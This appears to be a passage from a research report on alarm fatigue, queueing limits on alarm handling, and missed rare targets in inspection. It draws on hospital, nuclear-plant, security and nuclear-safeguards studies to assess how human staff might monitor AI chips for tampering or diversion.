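An unanswered alarm may mean that a nurse has stopped caring about alarms, or that she has good reason to think this one is harmless. For *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), observers followed nine nurses on a children's ward and recorded how they responded to alarms and why. They documented 207 responses over 61.3 patient-hours. The nurse was outside the patient's room for 45 of these responses, and in 30 of those 45 cases (67%) she decided not to go in. Only 14 of the 207 responses led to a clinical intervention, such as clearing an airway or adjusting the oxygen supply.

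When the nurses stayed away, it was usually because the alarm had been brief, a colleague or a parent was with the child, or the nurse had recently checked the patient. The researchers concluded that the nurses considered their decisions clinically appropriate. This is plausible, but people tend to think harder about a decision when they know they have to explain it, and the researchers acknowledge that nurses may act more automatically when nobody is watching. The researchers also could not check which alarms were accurate, so they could not tell whether the nurses had judged correctly.

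Most alarms drew no visible response that observers could ask about, so nobody knows how many of them a nurse had heard and dismissed. In the sessions with complete data, the monitors logged 483 alarms and the observers recorded 175 responses (36%). In two observations, a nurse said she couldn't hear one patient's alarms from another patient's room, which is a problem with the building or the equipment, not fatigue.

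A Dutch study offers firmer evidence that nurses use judgment in deciding which alarms to answer. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) monitored the private rooms of ten newborns in intensive care for a total of 99 days and recorded 5,451 critical alarms. When nurses were outside the room, they came in within 90 seconds for only 26% of alarms. But the alarms also went to a handheld device that the nurses carried. In a questionnaire, only 23% said they went to the room immediately, and nurses said they looked at the device and considered the baby's history before deciding whether to go.

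The nurses' behavior broadly matched this account. They were more likely to respond to a slow heartbeat than to low oxygen, and they responded faster to babies who were unstable than to those with chronic illness. They were also more likely to respond to longer alarms. The median alarm lasted ten seconds for low oxygen and six seconds for a slow heartbeat, so many had stopped before a nurse could have reached the room. Waiting a few seconds was an easy way to screen out alarms that would stop on their own.

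Alarm readers could also wait to see whether a chip's slow reply resolves itself, since network congestion often clears. Waiting would be riskier with a tamper alarm, because the signal may stop when a thief closes the enclosure again.

Nurses' accounts show how sensible shortcuts can turn into bad habits. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), one intensive care nurse said that if the same alarm kept sounding for a patient who had been there several days, she would silence it without checking. Another described a patient whose blood pressure suddenly dropped while a colleague had her back turned. Someone had silenced the blood pressure alarm, so nobody noticed in time. Staff resuscitated the patient, but the recovery was not as good as they had hoped.

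### Deaths linked to alarms

The main official count of harm is in *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013), published by the largest accreditor of US health care organizations. It reports 80 deaths and 13 serious injuries related to alarms in the Commission's database of serious adverse events. ECRI (2013), a patient safety organization, adds that these were among 98 events between January 2009 and June 2012, and that the other five led to extra care or a longer stay. A Food and Drug Administration database recorded more than 560 alarm-related deaths over a similar four-year period.

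Alarm-related events include more than ignored alarms. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert, Issue 50* lists the factors that contributed to the reported events, and a single event could have several. Staff had inappropriately turned off alarm signals in 36 cases, the alarm system was absent or inadequate in 30, the signal was not audible everywhere in 25, and the settings were wrong in 21. In some of these cases, there may have been no alarm for a nurse to ignore. The alert names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it.

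The figures are also weak evidence of how often such deaths happen. Hospitals report to the database voluntarily, alarm-related events are known to be underreported, and the Joint Commission warns against drawing conclusions about their frequency. The deaths show that a failure somewhere between the sensor and the nurse can kill a patient, but not how much the risk rises with each additional false alarm. The studies of response times measure delay precisely but include very few emergencies.

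Newer research has mostly confirmed that alarms change behavior but has not closed this gap. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that covered alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 reported positive ones, and four were mixed. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have signaled a deteriorating patient, and some hospitals disabled or avoided alarms because nurses found them exhausting.

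A slow response to an alarm does not always mean a missed emergency, because other people may step in. In a study described by AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, researchers simulated alarms for dangerously low oxygen on children's wards and identified four backups: a second notification, help from teammates, monitors that staff can see from outside the room, and someone already at the bedside. A person reading chip alarms alone at night might have none of these backups.

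Simulation could also help with the shortage of real emergencies. *Protocol for a new method to measure physiologic monitor alarm responsiveness* (Luo, McLoone and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to stage alarms on working hospital units and measure how often and how quickly staff respond, so researchers don't have to wait for a patient to deteriorate.

### Alerts on screens

Clinicians also see written alerts in electronic health records, such as drug interaction warnings or vaccine reminders. These are closer to the messages an alarm reader would see, and the software records whether the clinician accepts each one. Clinicians usually override these alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite override rates of 49% to 96% from earlier research and try to explain them.

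One study of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City compared two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. They may be overloaded, with too many alerts and too little time or attention to pick out the useful ones. Or they may become desensitized, so that an alert loses some of its effect with each exposure. The data covered January 2010 to June 2013 and included about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders. The reminders are more informative than the drug alerts, because fewer than 1% of drug alerts were successful, which left little room for any factor to lower acceptance further.

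Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder for the same patient within a year. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no clear difference.

If the 30% drop is causal and holds at every volume, adding reminders eventually reduces the total number that clinicians accept. Going from three reminders per visit to six would cut the chance of accepting each one by about 66%, so clinicians would accept about 31% fewer in total. The total accepted would peak at around three reminders per visit, close to the study's median of 3.2. This is only an illustration, because clinicians who receive more reminders may also have more complicated patients, and Ancker and colleagues could adjust for that only roughly.

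When clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode later copies 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted the first. Fatigue could explain the difference, but a clinician who had a good reason to reject a reminder will often have the same reason when it reappears. Ancker and colleagues did not review whether overrides were appropriate, and they used repetition as a proxy for alerts that carry little information. A daily check on AI chips that keeps failing because of the same late update would produce this kind of repeat, and staff might then close the alarm out of habit on a day when the check fails for a different reason.

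The evidence against desensitization is weaker. Only six reminders were introduced during the study and had enough data to follow over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one of them, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But in another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

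Timing also matters. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described opening a patient's chart with a specific goal and being in no mood to deal with an unrelated alert. Some participants said useless alerts didn't tire them because they no longer relied on the alerts. An inspectorate that asked its staff whether they felt fatigued could get a reassuring answer from people who had stopped relying on the alarms.

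Ancker and colleagues' finding that workload made no difference calls for similar caution. Yearly visits measure how much a clinician worked, but not whether they were running late when an alert appeared. That kind of momentary pressure brought back the cry-wolf effect in Manzey and colleagues' experiments.

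## Alarms that arrive faster than operators can check them

Whether staff are overloaded depends on how fast alarms arrive, how long each takes to check and how many people are checking. Queueing theory, first developed for telephone exchanges, shows how these factors combine. Nuclear and chemical plants provide examples of what operators do when alarms arrive faster than they can check them.

### How a queue builds up

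Utilization is the share of staff time taken up by incoming alarms. An operator who needs 45 seconds per check can complete 80 checks an hour, so 40 alarms an hour would keep them busy half the time. Some alarms would still have to wait, because they arrive at irregular intervals. If two arrive ten seconds apart, the second has to wait even on a quiet night, and the operator can't use idle time from earlier in the shift to check it sooner. As utilization rises, the operator has fewer gaps in which to catch up, and as it nears 100%, the average wait grows without limit.

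Bandlow, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization*, use a formula from research on call centers to estimate the average wait:

W = ((1 + C²) / 2) × W(M/M/k)

W is the average time before somebody starts to check an alarm, and k is the number of operators, who share one queue and take alarms in order of arrival. W(M/M/k) is the average wait in a standard textbook queue. The first M means that alarms arrive at random and independently of one another. The second means that checking times also vary at random, with many short checks and a few long ones. The wait in this standard queue is:

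W(M/M/k) = B / (kμ − λ)

Here λ is the number of alarms that arrive per hour and μ is the number that one operator can check per hour, so a team of k operators has a spare capacity of kμ − λ. B is the chance that every operator is busy when an alarm arrives. With a single operator, B equals utilization.

C adjusts the result for variation in checking times. It is their standard deviation (a measure of spread) divided by their mean. If every check takes equally long, C is 0 and the wait is half that of the standard queue. If C is 1, the wait is the same as in the standard queue.

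The table applies the formula to checks that average 45 seconds and vary little (C = 0.1), the values Bandlow and colleagues use.

| Alarms per day | Utilization with one operator | Average wait, one operator | Average wait, two operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 | 50% | 23 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 1,440 | 75% | 68 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 1,728 | 90% | 3.4 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 1,824 | 95% | 7.2 minutes | 7 seconds |
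| 1,901 | 99% | 38 minutes | 7 seconds |

When volume rises from 1,440 to 1,901 alarms a day, a lone operator's workload grows by about a third, but alarms wait more than 30 times as long on average. A second operator nearly eliminates the wait at all these volumes if both take alarms from the same queue. If 1,728 alarms a day were split evenly between two operators with separate lists of sites, the average wait would be about 19 seconds instead of 6, because one operator could be idle while the other had a backlog.

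Variation in checking times can matter as much as the number of alarms. Suppose 19 alarms out of 20 take one minute to check and the twentieth takes an hour. The mean is just under four minutes, and the standard deviation is about 3.3 times the mean. With about 12 alarms an hour, a lone operator would be busy 80% of the time, and the average alarm would wait about an hour and a half. If every check took four minutes, the total work would be about the same, but the average wait would be only eight minutes. Alarms from AI chips could easily have this pattern, since a glance at the maintenance calendar would settle most of them and a few would need a series of phone calls.

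### Sandia's model of an alarm station

Bandlow and most of her colleagues worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory whose research includes the protection of nuclear sites. They calculated how often guards would still stop an intruder in time if alarms had to wait in the queue. Security systems are commonly designed on the assumption that an operator is free to look at an alarm the moment it goes off.

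Their main example is an imaginary square site, 400 meters on each side, with a target at the center, three fences and 272 sensors. Guards take about 70 seconds to respond once an operator has confirmed that an alarm is real. The intruder keeps moving toward the target while the alarm waits to be checked, so any time it spends in the queue reduces the chance of stopping them.

If each check takes 45 seconds, a desk staffed by one operator at a time can handle at most 1,920 checks in 24 hours without a break, or 640 in an eight-hour shift. Alarms have to wait even when the daily total is well below the 24-hour limit. At 960 alarms a day, the average wait is 23 seconds, about half as long as a check. At 1,440 alarms a day, the wait is about as long as the guards take to respond.

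In the model, more sensitive sensors produce more false alarms. A sensor with a hit rate of 30% raises about one alarm a day, and one with a hit rate of 90% raises about ten, so the site's daily total ranges from 272 to 2,720. One operator falls permanently behind when each sensor raises seven alarms a day, at a hit rate of about 76%. With one operator and a hit rate of 90%, the calculated chance of stopping an intruder is zero. Two operators also struggle at the highest volumes, while teams of three to five cope.

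As with probability matching, a sensor that detects more can lead to fewer intruders being caught, but here the operator still trusts the alarms and runs out of time. The result of zero is too pessimistic because it assumes the operator checks every alarm in order, however long the queue becomes. A real operator would skip some alarms and might happen to check the right one. Bandlow and colleagues left skipped alarms and prioritization for later work.

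They also ran a version in which operators lose trust as alarms become more frequent. Operators respond immediately when each receives up to 960 alarms a day, hesitate for 10 seconds at up to 1,920, and hesitate for 20 seconds above that. A short hesitation can have a large effect because it also delays every alarm further back in the queue. At 1,440 alarms a day, adding 10 seconds to each check would keep a lone operator busy 92% of the time instead of 75%, and raise the average wait from 68 seconds to about five minutes.

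In Sandia's results, this added delay greatly reduced the chance that a team of two would stop an intruder at the highest alarm volume. It made no difference to teams of three to five, partly because of where the thresholds were set. When three people share 2,720 alarms, each gets about 907, just below the level at which trust starts to fall in the model.

The model also compares a 324-sensor design, which costs $115 million over ten years with five operators, with a 184-sensor design, which costs $67 million with three. If operators always judge alarms correctly, the smaller system has at least an 80% chance of stopping an intruder with only two operators. If they recognize a real intrusion only 60% of the time, the smaller system never reaches 80%, and the site would need the larger one with about four operators. Removing sensors to save staff is therefore safer when the remaining alarms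 are easy to judge.

Bandlow and colleagues had no data on real alarm station operators and describe their inputs as notional. The 10- and 20-second delays are assumptions, because the studies they found of how response times change with reliability involved tasks too different from an alarm operator's job. They also report that even the larger teams took well over 45 seconds to process an alarm. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives an average wait of only about three seconds for three operators and 2,720 alarms a day. The model is best used to show how sharply waits can rise, and a real site would need to put in its own checking times.

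A more general problem is that the formula assumes alarms are independent and arrive at a steady average rate. In practice, a storm can set off sensors along a whole fence, and a late software update can make hundreds of chips fail their integrity checks at once. If 300 alarms arrive within ten minutes and each takes 45 seconds to check, one operator needs almost four hours to check them all, even if the rest of the day is quiet.

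### The alarms at Three Mile Island

The best-known burst of alarms came on March 28, 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the operators did not recognize the problem in time, and part of the reactor core melted.

*The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2000, summarizes the findings of two official inquiries into the alarms during the Three Mile Island accident. The President's Commission, chaired by John Kemeny, found that more than 100 alarms came on in the first few minutes and that operators had difficulty telling the significant ones from the rest. The NRC's own inquiry, led by Mitchell Rogovin, concluded that the alarms had been "of little use" because so many were flashing in almost random places. Some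 important alarms were outside the operators' direct view, and they sounded the same as minor ones.

The operators said the constant buzzing and flashing made their job harder. They could press a single button to silence every sound and stop every light from flashing, but then they lost the signals that showed which alarms were new.

The Rogovin inquiry commissioned a closer study of the control room. For *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) built a full-scale copy of the panels from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through their actions during the first 150 minutes of the accident. They found that the alarm panels were poorly organized, often hard to read and not arranged by priority. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. Operators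 had made 800 changes to the labels on controls and displays, which suggests they had struggled with the design long before the accident.

Alarm overload was not the only cause of the accident. Malone and colleagues blamed the operators' errors on the equipment, the presentation of information, the emergency procedures and the training, rather than on any deficiency in the operators. For example, operators most needed practice in diagnosing faults, but only 5% of their training time was on simulators. With fewer alarms, the crew might still have misread the situation. The accident is still a standard lesson in alarm design. IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), a guide from an association of oil and gas producers, uses it as a case study.

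### Why one fault sets off hundreds of alarms

A single fault can cause a flood of alarms if the alarms are set for only one operating condition. *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, explains that most alarms at nuclear plants are set for steady operation at full power. Designers aim for a "dark board," with no alarms lit during normal operation, which makes a single fault easy to see. But when the reactor shuts down, hundreds of readings leave their full-power range at about the same time and set off alarms.

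Other design choices also increase the number of alarms. Designers usually gave each condition its own alarm, so a stopped pump may set off one alarm for the pump and another for the resulting low flow. Several instruments may measure the same quantity and each raise an alarm. A reading that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm repeatedly. Many systems also signal when an alarm clears.

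At one plant that EPRI examined, about 125 alarms came on in the ten minutes after an uncomplicated shutdown, or about one every five seconds. These were a third of the alarms on the panels. Plant records show 334 alarm events after a shutdown caused by a generator problem and 520 after one caused by a control circuit, counting alarms that cleared as well as those that came on.

Operators often ignore the alarms at this stage. EPRI describes them turning to other displays and written emergency procedures, and silencing the horns so they can hear one another. After the flood of alarms subsides, someone reviews them for anything unusual. This is a sensible response by trained people, and it differs from alarm fatigue because they still trust the alarms. It works because they have other ways to see what the plant is doing, which people reading alarms from AI chips would mostly lack.

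Even control room operators may miss a second fault during a flood of alarms. In a 1980s simulator experiment reviewed in the NRC report, operators detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario but only 51% of those that came late. Filtering out about half the alarms made little difference. The experiment changed the filtering and the display at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

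Two other studies in the same review were more encouraging. In one, nine crews used a Japanese system that ranked alarms by priority. They identified the second fault sooner in three of four scenarios, though they were no faster to identify the first. In the other, hiding the alarms that normally follow a shutdown halved the number of unusual alarms that operators missed.

Operators are more likely to miss a second event when an adversary can choose its timing, which isn't the case with equipment failures at a nuclear plant. A smuggler could wait for a software update that is likely to cause many failed checks, then remove chips while staff are working through those failures.

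### Testing alarm reduction in a simulator

The NRC report's own experiment was an attempt to separate the effects that earlier studies had mixed together. Twelve professional operators from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland worked in two-person crews in a full control room simulator at Halden, Norway. The experiment varied three features of the alarm system:

- **Display:** Alarms appeared as tiles in fixed positions, as a small set of tiles with a scrolling list, or as part of the diagrams used to run the plant, also with a list.
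- **Processing:** The system showed all alarms, removed nuisance alarms, or removed both nuisance alarms and those that repeated what operators already knew. About 50% of alarms remained at the middle level and 25% at the highest.
- **Availability:** Alarms that the system had screened out either went to a separate low-priority list or stayed hidden until an operator asked for them.

Testing every combination would have been too expensive, so the researchers chose eight. Each crew faced one simple and one complex fault with each combination, for 96 trials in all.

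To measure performance, the researchers compared five plant readings with the best values achievable in each scenario and had an expert score the crew's actions against a list prepared in advance. They also paused the simulation three times in each scenario, blanked the screens and asked operators what was happening in the plant. Operators rated their workload and ranked the alarm systems at the end.

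Every crew detected the faults and dealt with them effectively, whichever alarm system it had, and the condition of the plant did not differ measurably between systems. The experts' scores did differ. With the mixed display of tiles and a list, crews averaged 76 when the system removed the most alarms and 68 when it removed only nuisance alarms, but they did about as well when it removed none as when it removed the most. If fewer alarms had simply made the job easier, scores should have risen with each reduction.

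The best display depended on the situation. When alarms were unprocessed or only nuisance alarms were removed, crews using tiles scored 88 on simple faults and 70 on complex ones, while crews using the mixed display scored 75 and 73. Hiding the screened-out alarms seemed to help operators understand the situation early in a scenario but worsened their understanding later.

Operators' opinions were much clearer than their results. All 12 ranked the unprocessed alarms last, and ten ranked the greatest reduction first. Ten also preferred hiding alarms to moving them to a separate low-priority list, which they thought might distract them or be mistaken for the main one. They still wanted access to hidden alarms, partly to confirm that a shutdown was proceeding as expected. When there were many alarms, many operators stopped scrolling through the lists and looked only at the tiles.

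According to the researchers, performance varied so little because all the systems were well designed, the control room offered plenty of other information, and operators changed how they gathered it. This is plausible, but with only six crews, the experiment could also have missed real differences. The researchers ran many statistical tests and counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 10% of the time, so some of the differences they found are probably spurious. They also deliberately avoided testing a bad alarm system. The results suggest that skilled crews in a good control room can cope with many alarms, but they don't show that alarm overload is harmless elsewhere.

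The NRC used the results when it revised its guidance for reviewing control rooms. Its *Advanced Alarm Systems* reports that recent research had strengthened the case for reducing alarms, keeping hidden alarms accessible, and giving operators information about an alarm's reliability and ways to confirm it.

### Limits on alarm rates

Two documents have shaped how the process industries limit alarms: EEMUA 191, a guide from the British-based Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. The limits usually quoted from them are about one alarm per operator every ten minutes (144 a day) as an acceptable rate, and about two (288 a day) as the most an operator can manage over the long run.

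*Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), defines an alarm flood as a rate above what the operator can effectively manage, such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. It treats the flood as over when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. Floods need a separate limit because an average can hide them. A desk that receives 144 alarms in one hour and none for the rest of the day meets the daily target.

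Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, an article from a maker of control systems, gives typical targets of one to two alarms per ten minutes and fewer than 288 a day. It recommends action when alarms exceed three per ten minutes or 432 a day. Fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods should contain more than ten alarms.

These figures predate the current edition of EEMUA 191, issued in November 2024 (EEMUA 2024). Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the new edition has a different structure, updated terminology and new material on remote sites. Anyone writing the limits into a contract or regulation should check them against the new text. HSE, the UK's safety regulator, recognizes a related standard, BS EN 62682, as good practice for alarm systems in the process industries (*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*).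 BS EN 62682 is the British version of an international standard based on ISA-18.2.

The limits appear to rest mainly on professional judgment. EEMUA says that alarm experts working on high-hazard sites wrote its guide and drew on real-world safety experience. The first edition, from 1999, followed a survey of refineries, chemical plants, power stations and other sites for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Campbell Brown (1997) describes the survey in *Synopsis*, in notes on a meeting of alarm specialists. Some sites averaged more than one alarm every two minutes, and operators sometimes accepted alarms "blindly." That is good evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show that operators start to miss real events at two alarms per ten minutes rather than four. In its 2000 report, the NRC said that neither its simulator study nor other research could establish how much alarm reduction was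 needed to improve performance.

Experts have also set quite different targets. Another speaker at the 1997 meeting gave typical nuclear targets of 24 alarms a day on average and six a minute at peak. The average target is six times stricter than one alarm per ten minutes, but the peak target, if it lasted, would far exceed the threshold for an alarm flood. Actual rates were about 500 a day early in a plant's life and 600 a minute during floods.

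Sizewell B, a nuclear plant in England, averaged 730 alarms a day that needed operators' attention, and nearly 6,000 more that were only for information. In March 1997, just 70 of its roughly 11,000 alarm points produced half of the alarms that needed attention. Alarm activity followed a daily and weekly pattern, which suggested that routine maintenance was a major cause. Fixing a few sources can therefore greatly reduce the number of alarms. But Sizewell's operators had grown used to frequent alarms and resisted attempts to reduce them, unlike the operators at Halden.

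The table compares the limits with Sandia's notional bands and with the rate at Sizewell B, which is for the whole plant, not per operator.

| | Alarms per ten minutes | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable in the process industries | About 1 | 144 |
| Manageable in the process industries | About 2 | 288 |
| Alarm flood | More than 10 | Not a daily measure |
| Top of Sandia's "low" band | 6.7 | 960 |
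| Top of Sandia's "medium" band | 13.3 | 1,920 |
| Sizewell B in 1997 | 5.1 | 730 |

Bandlow and colleagues say they based their bands on the categories in EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2, but their numbers are far higher. The top of the band they treat as acceptable is nearly seven times the usual limit, and the top of the band they treat as manageable would be a continuous alarm flood. They set the upper limit of the medium band at 1,920 a day, the number of checks an operator could theoretically complete, and halved it for the low band.

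Part of the gap may reflect a difference between the jobs. A guard may need only 45 seconds to look at a camera image and decide whether someone is at the fence, so two alarms per ten minutes would take up 15% of the guard's time. A plant operator may have to find the cause of an alarm and correct it while running the rest of the plant. If that takes five minutes, two alarms per ten minutes would take up all of the operator's time. An alarm that requires a phone call to a data center is closer to the plant operator's case, so Sandia's bands would be a poor guide to how many of those alarms one person can handle.

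## How rarity affects inspectors searching for tampering

Field inspectors may miss tampering because nearly every seal they examine is intact. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, this prevalence effect can occur without a history of false alarms. Psychologists study it by varying how often a target appears while keeping the search itself the same.

### Why people miss rare targets

In the best-known experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked 12 people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects (*Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, 2005). The first two columns of the table give their results, and the other two show what those results would mean over 1,000 images.

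| Images containing a tool | Tools missed | Tools per 1,000 images | Tools missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

When prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, the share of tools that people missed more than quadrupled, but the number they missed fell because there were so few to find. Overall accuracy would therefore rise from 96.5% to about 99.7%, and a supervisor who tracked only that figure would think the search for rare targets was going better.

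People miss rare targets partly because they give up sooner. Participants took much less time to decide that an image contained no tool when only 1% of images contained one. Research on baggage screening reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, so they may never look at the target.

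People also demand stronger evidence before they say "yes." An inspector might look straight at a scratched seal and put the scratch down to ordinary handling. Some of this caution is justified. If an inspector weighs the costs of both kinds of mistake, they should report tampering when:

L > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false report / cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of seals that have been tampered with, and L is how many times more likely such a scratch is on a tampered seal than on an intact one. If a miss and a false report are equally harmful, reporting the scratch is justified only if L exceeds 1 when half the seals are tampered with, 99 when one in 100 is, and 999 when one in 1,000 is. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false report, the last threshold falls to about 10.

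An inspector may not weigh false reports and missed tampering this way, though. A false report means an angry site manager and a day of paperwork, while nobody may ever find out about a miss. An inspector who responds to those pressures will demand too much evidence before reporting, even if they understand how rare tampering is.

Rarity can also make people less strict. In some experiments, people began to accept more doubtful items as targets when clear ones became rare. The effect may depend on whether people find out after each decision if they were right. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines this question for visual search. Inspectors would get little feedback of this kind, so some might start to report ordinary scratches as tampering.

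Giving inspectors more time should help if they stop searching too soon, but not if they see the evidence and dismiss it. In experiments where people compared a face with the photo on an ID card, they missed mismatches when these were rare, even with unlimited time. In another search experiment, people often knew that a target was there but had answered too quickly, and they could catch their mistakes when they were allowed to correct their last answer.

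### Whether training and experience help

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new US airport screeners and found that they missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, as untrained people do. Targets were common in only one of the five blocks of images, which was also the only block where screeners learned whether their answers were right. The feedback could therefore explain some of the difference.

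Specialists with far more experience than new officers also show the effect. In North America, screening finds about three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session.

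The images were the same in both settings, so harder cases can't explain the result. But the settings differed in other ways, such as the interruptions in a working clinic and the consequences of calling a healthy woman back for more tests. Field inspectors would face similar pressures, so the clinical result is probably a better guide to their work than the laboratory result.

Checking identity documents is similar to checking seals and serial numbers, since both involve deciding whether an item is genuine. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals failed to detect fake IDs when fakes were rare. An inspector who has spent ten years looking at genuine seals has had hardly any practice at recognizing a forgery.

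The effect depends on the task. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which compared radiologists with novices in a fairly easy search for lesions, misses did not rise when targets were rare. Inspectors would probably notice a seal hanging from a torn wire even if they rarely saw one. They are more likely to miss a good copy of a seal, or a seal that someone has opened and carefully closed again.

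Some kinds of target can be much rarer than targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of a mobile game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players had little practice with the rarest items, so these may have been harder to recognize as well as less expected. Either way, inspectors who often find broken seals could still be poor at spotting a kind of tampering they have never seen.

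### How long people have been watching

The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection the longer someone keeps watch. It is easy to confuse with the prevalence effect because long watches usually involve rare events. A break can restore a tired person's attention, but tampering is just as rare afterward.

In most vigilance experiments, people wait for a brief signal and miss it if their attention drifts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in a search task, the image stays in view until the searcher chooses to move on. A seal also stays in place, so an inspector who misses a broken one has usually looked too briefly or misjudged what they saw. Inspectors will still get tired on a long visit, but the vigilance decrement is a greater risk for people watching live camera feeds. The risk is lower for people reading a list of alarms, because an alarm can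 stay on the screen until someone closes it.

People watching cameras can also miss more threats when threats are rare. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, people in a simulated control room with several cameras missed about 45% of threats when there were only two in two hours, and 25% when threats came more often. This difference is an argument for planting test events. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes misses in moving displays to the amount of evidence people need before they react to an object, rather than to giving up early, so looking for longer may not be enough to fix the problem.

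### One target in a thousand

Most prevalence experiments use targets that are far more common than tampering is likely to be. Sandia, the US laboratory that modeled alarm stations, tried a lower rate. *Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science* (Speed, Wooy and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 58 people each completed 1,000 trials of a general search task that did not use real security images. Participants saw 1, 10, 100 or 500 targets, depending on their group, and the last trial always contained one. Each trial lasted at most seven seconds, so the trials themselves took less than two hours.

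In the rarest condition, the only target appeared in the final trial, and just one of the 14 participants found it. That person had raised no false alarms in the previous 999 trials, so their success did not come from saying "yes" often.

With only 14 people, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about a third. Even a third would be poor for a guard or an inspector, but rarity alone probably doesn't explain it. People found only about half the targets even when half the trials contained one, which suggests that the task was very hard or that they were rushing. Still, if each of the 14 had had a 50% chance of finding the final target, the odds of no more than one succeeding would have been about one in 1,000, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the two detection rates.

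Tiredness is a more plausible explanation, because the final trial came at the end of a long and repetitive session. The coin-flip figure is for the whole session. The final target might also have been unusually hard to see. Nobody in the group with 100 targets found it either, even though they had already seen 99 others. Speed and colleagues could not explain this and planned further experiments.

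Every group raised surprisingly few false alarms given how many targets it missed. Participants leaned strongly toward answering "no target," even when half the trials contained one. The experiment suggests that people may miss very rare targets almost every time, but it is too small and unusual to be the basis for a miss rate for inspectors of AI chips.

### What nuclear inspectors do

The existing job most like inspecting AI chips in the field is probably nuclear safeguards inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. They compare a site's records with its official declarations, check seal numbers against lists, look for signs of tampering, and take measurements. They may do this in hot, loud or cramped rooms, in protective clothing, while jet-lagged and short of time.

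In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 countries. It carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, an average of a little over two per location. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors also carried out more than 3,000 activities in 2023 and spent over 14,000 calendar days at these sites, an average of almost five days of inspectors' time per activity.

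Despite all this experience, nobody has published a miss rate for the job. Pavao and Conti (2023), in a presentation on human error in nuclear work, note that the effects of such errors on safeguards inspections are not publicly documented. Missing a tampered seal is unlikely to cause an accident that investigators can trace back to the error, as they could at Three Mile Island.

Sandia has filled a small part of this gap with mock inspections. In *Human Performance Testing for Cognitive Science-Informed Information Provision*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues gave 15 Sandia employees an "inspector's list" of seals and containers to compare with a "facility list" on the same screen. Some entries were missing, some matched only in part, and some had two neighboring digits swapped. The inspector's list was in random order, in numerical order or in roughly the same order as the facility list,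 with or without colors showing where each item should be.

Participants worked fastest when the two lists were in about the same order. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, but people missed more of the swapped digits with the similarly ordered lists. Gastelum and colleagues suggest that people who expected the entries to match were less likely to notice small differences. The experiment was small, so this is only a hint. If the effect is real, a company that wanted to hide a substituted chip could exploit it by giving the inspector a list in exactly the expected order.

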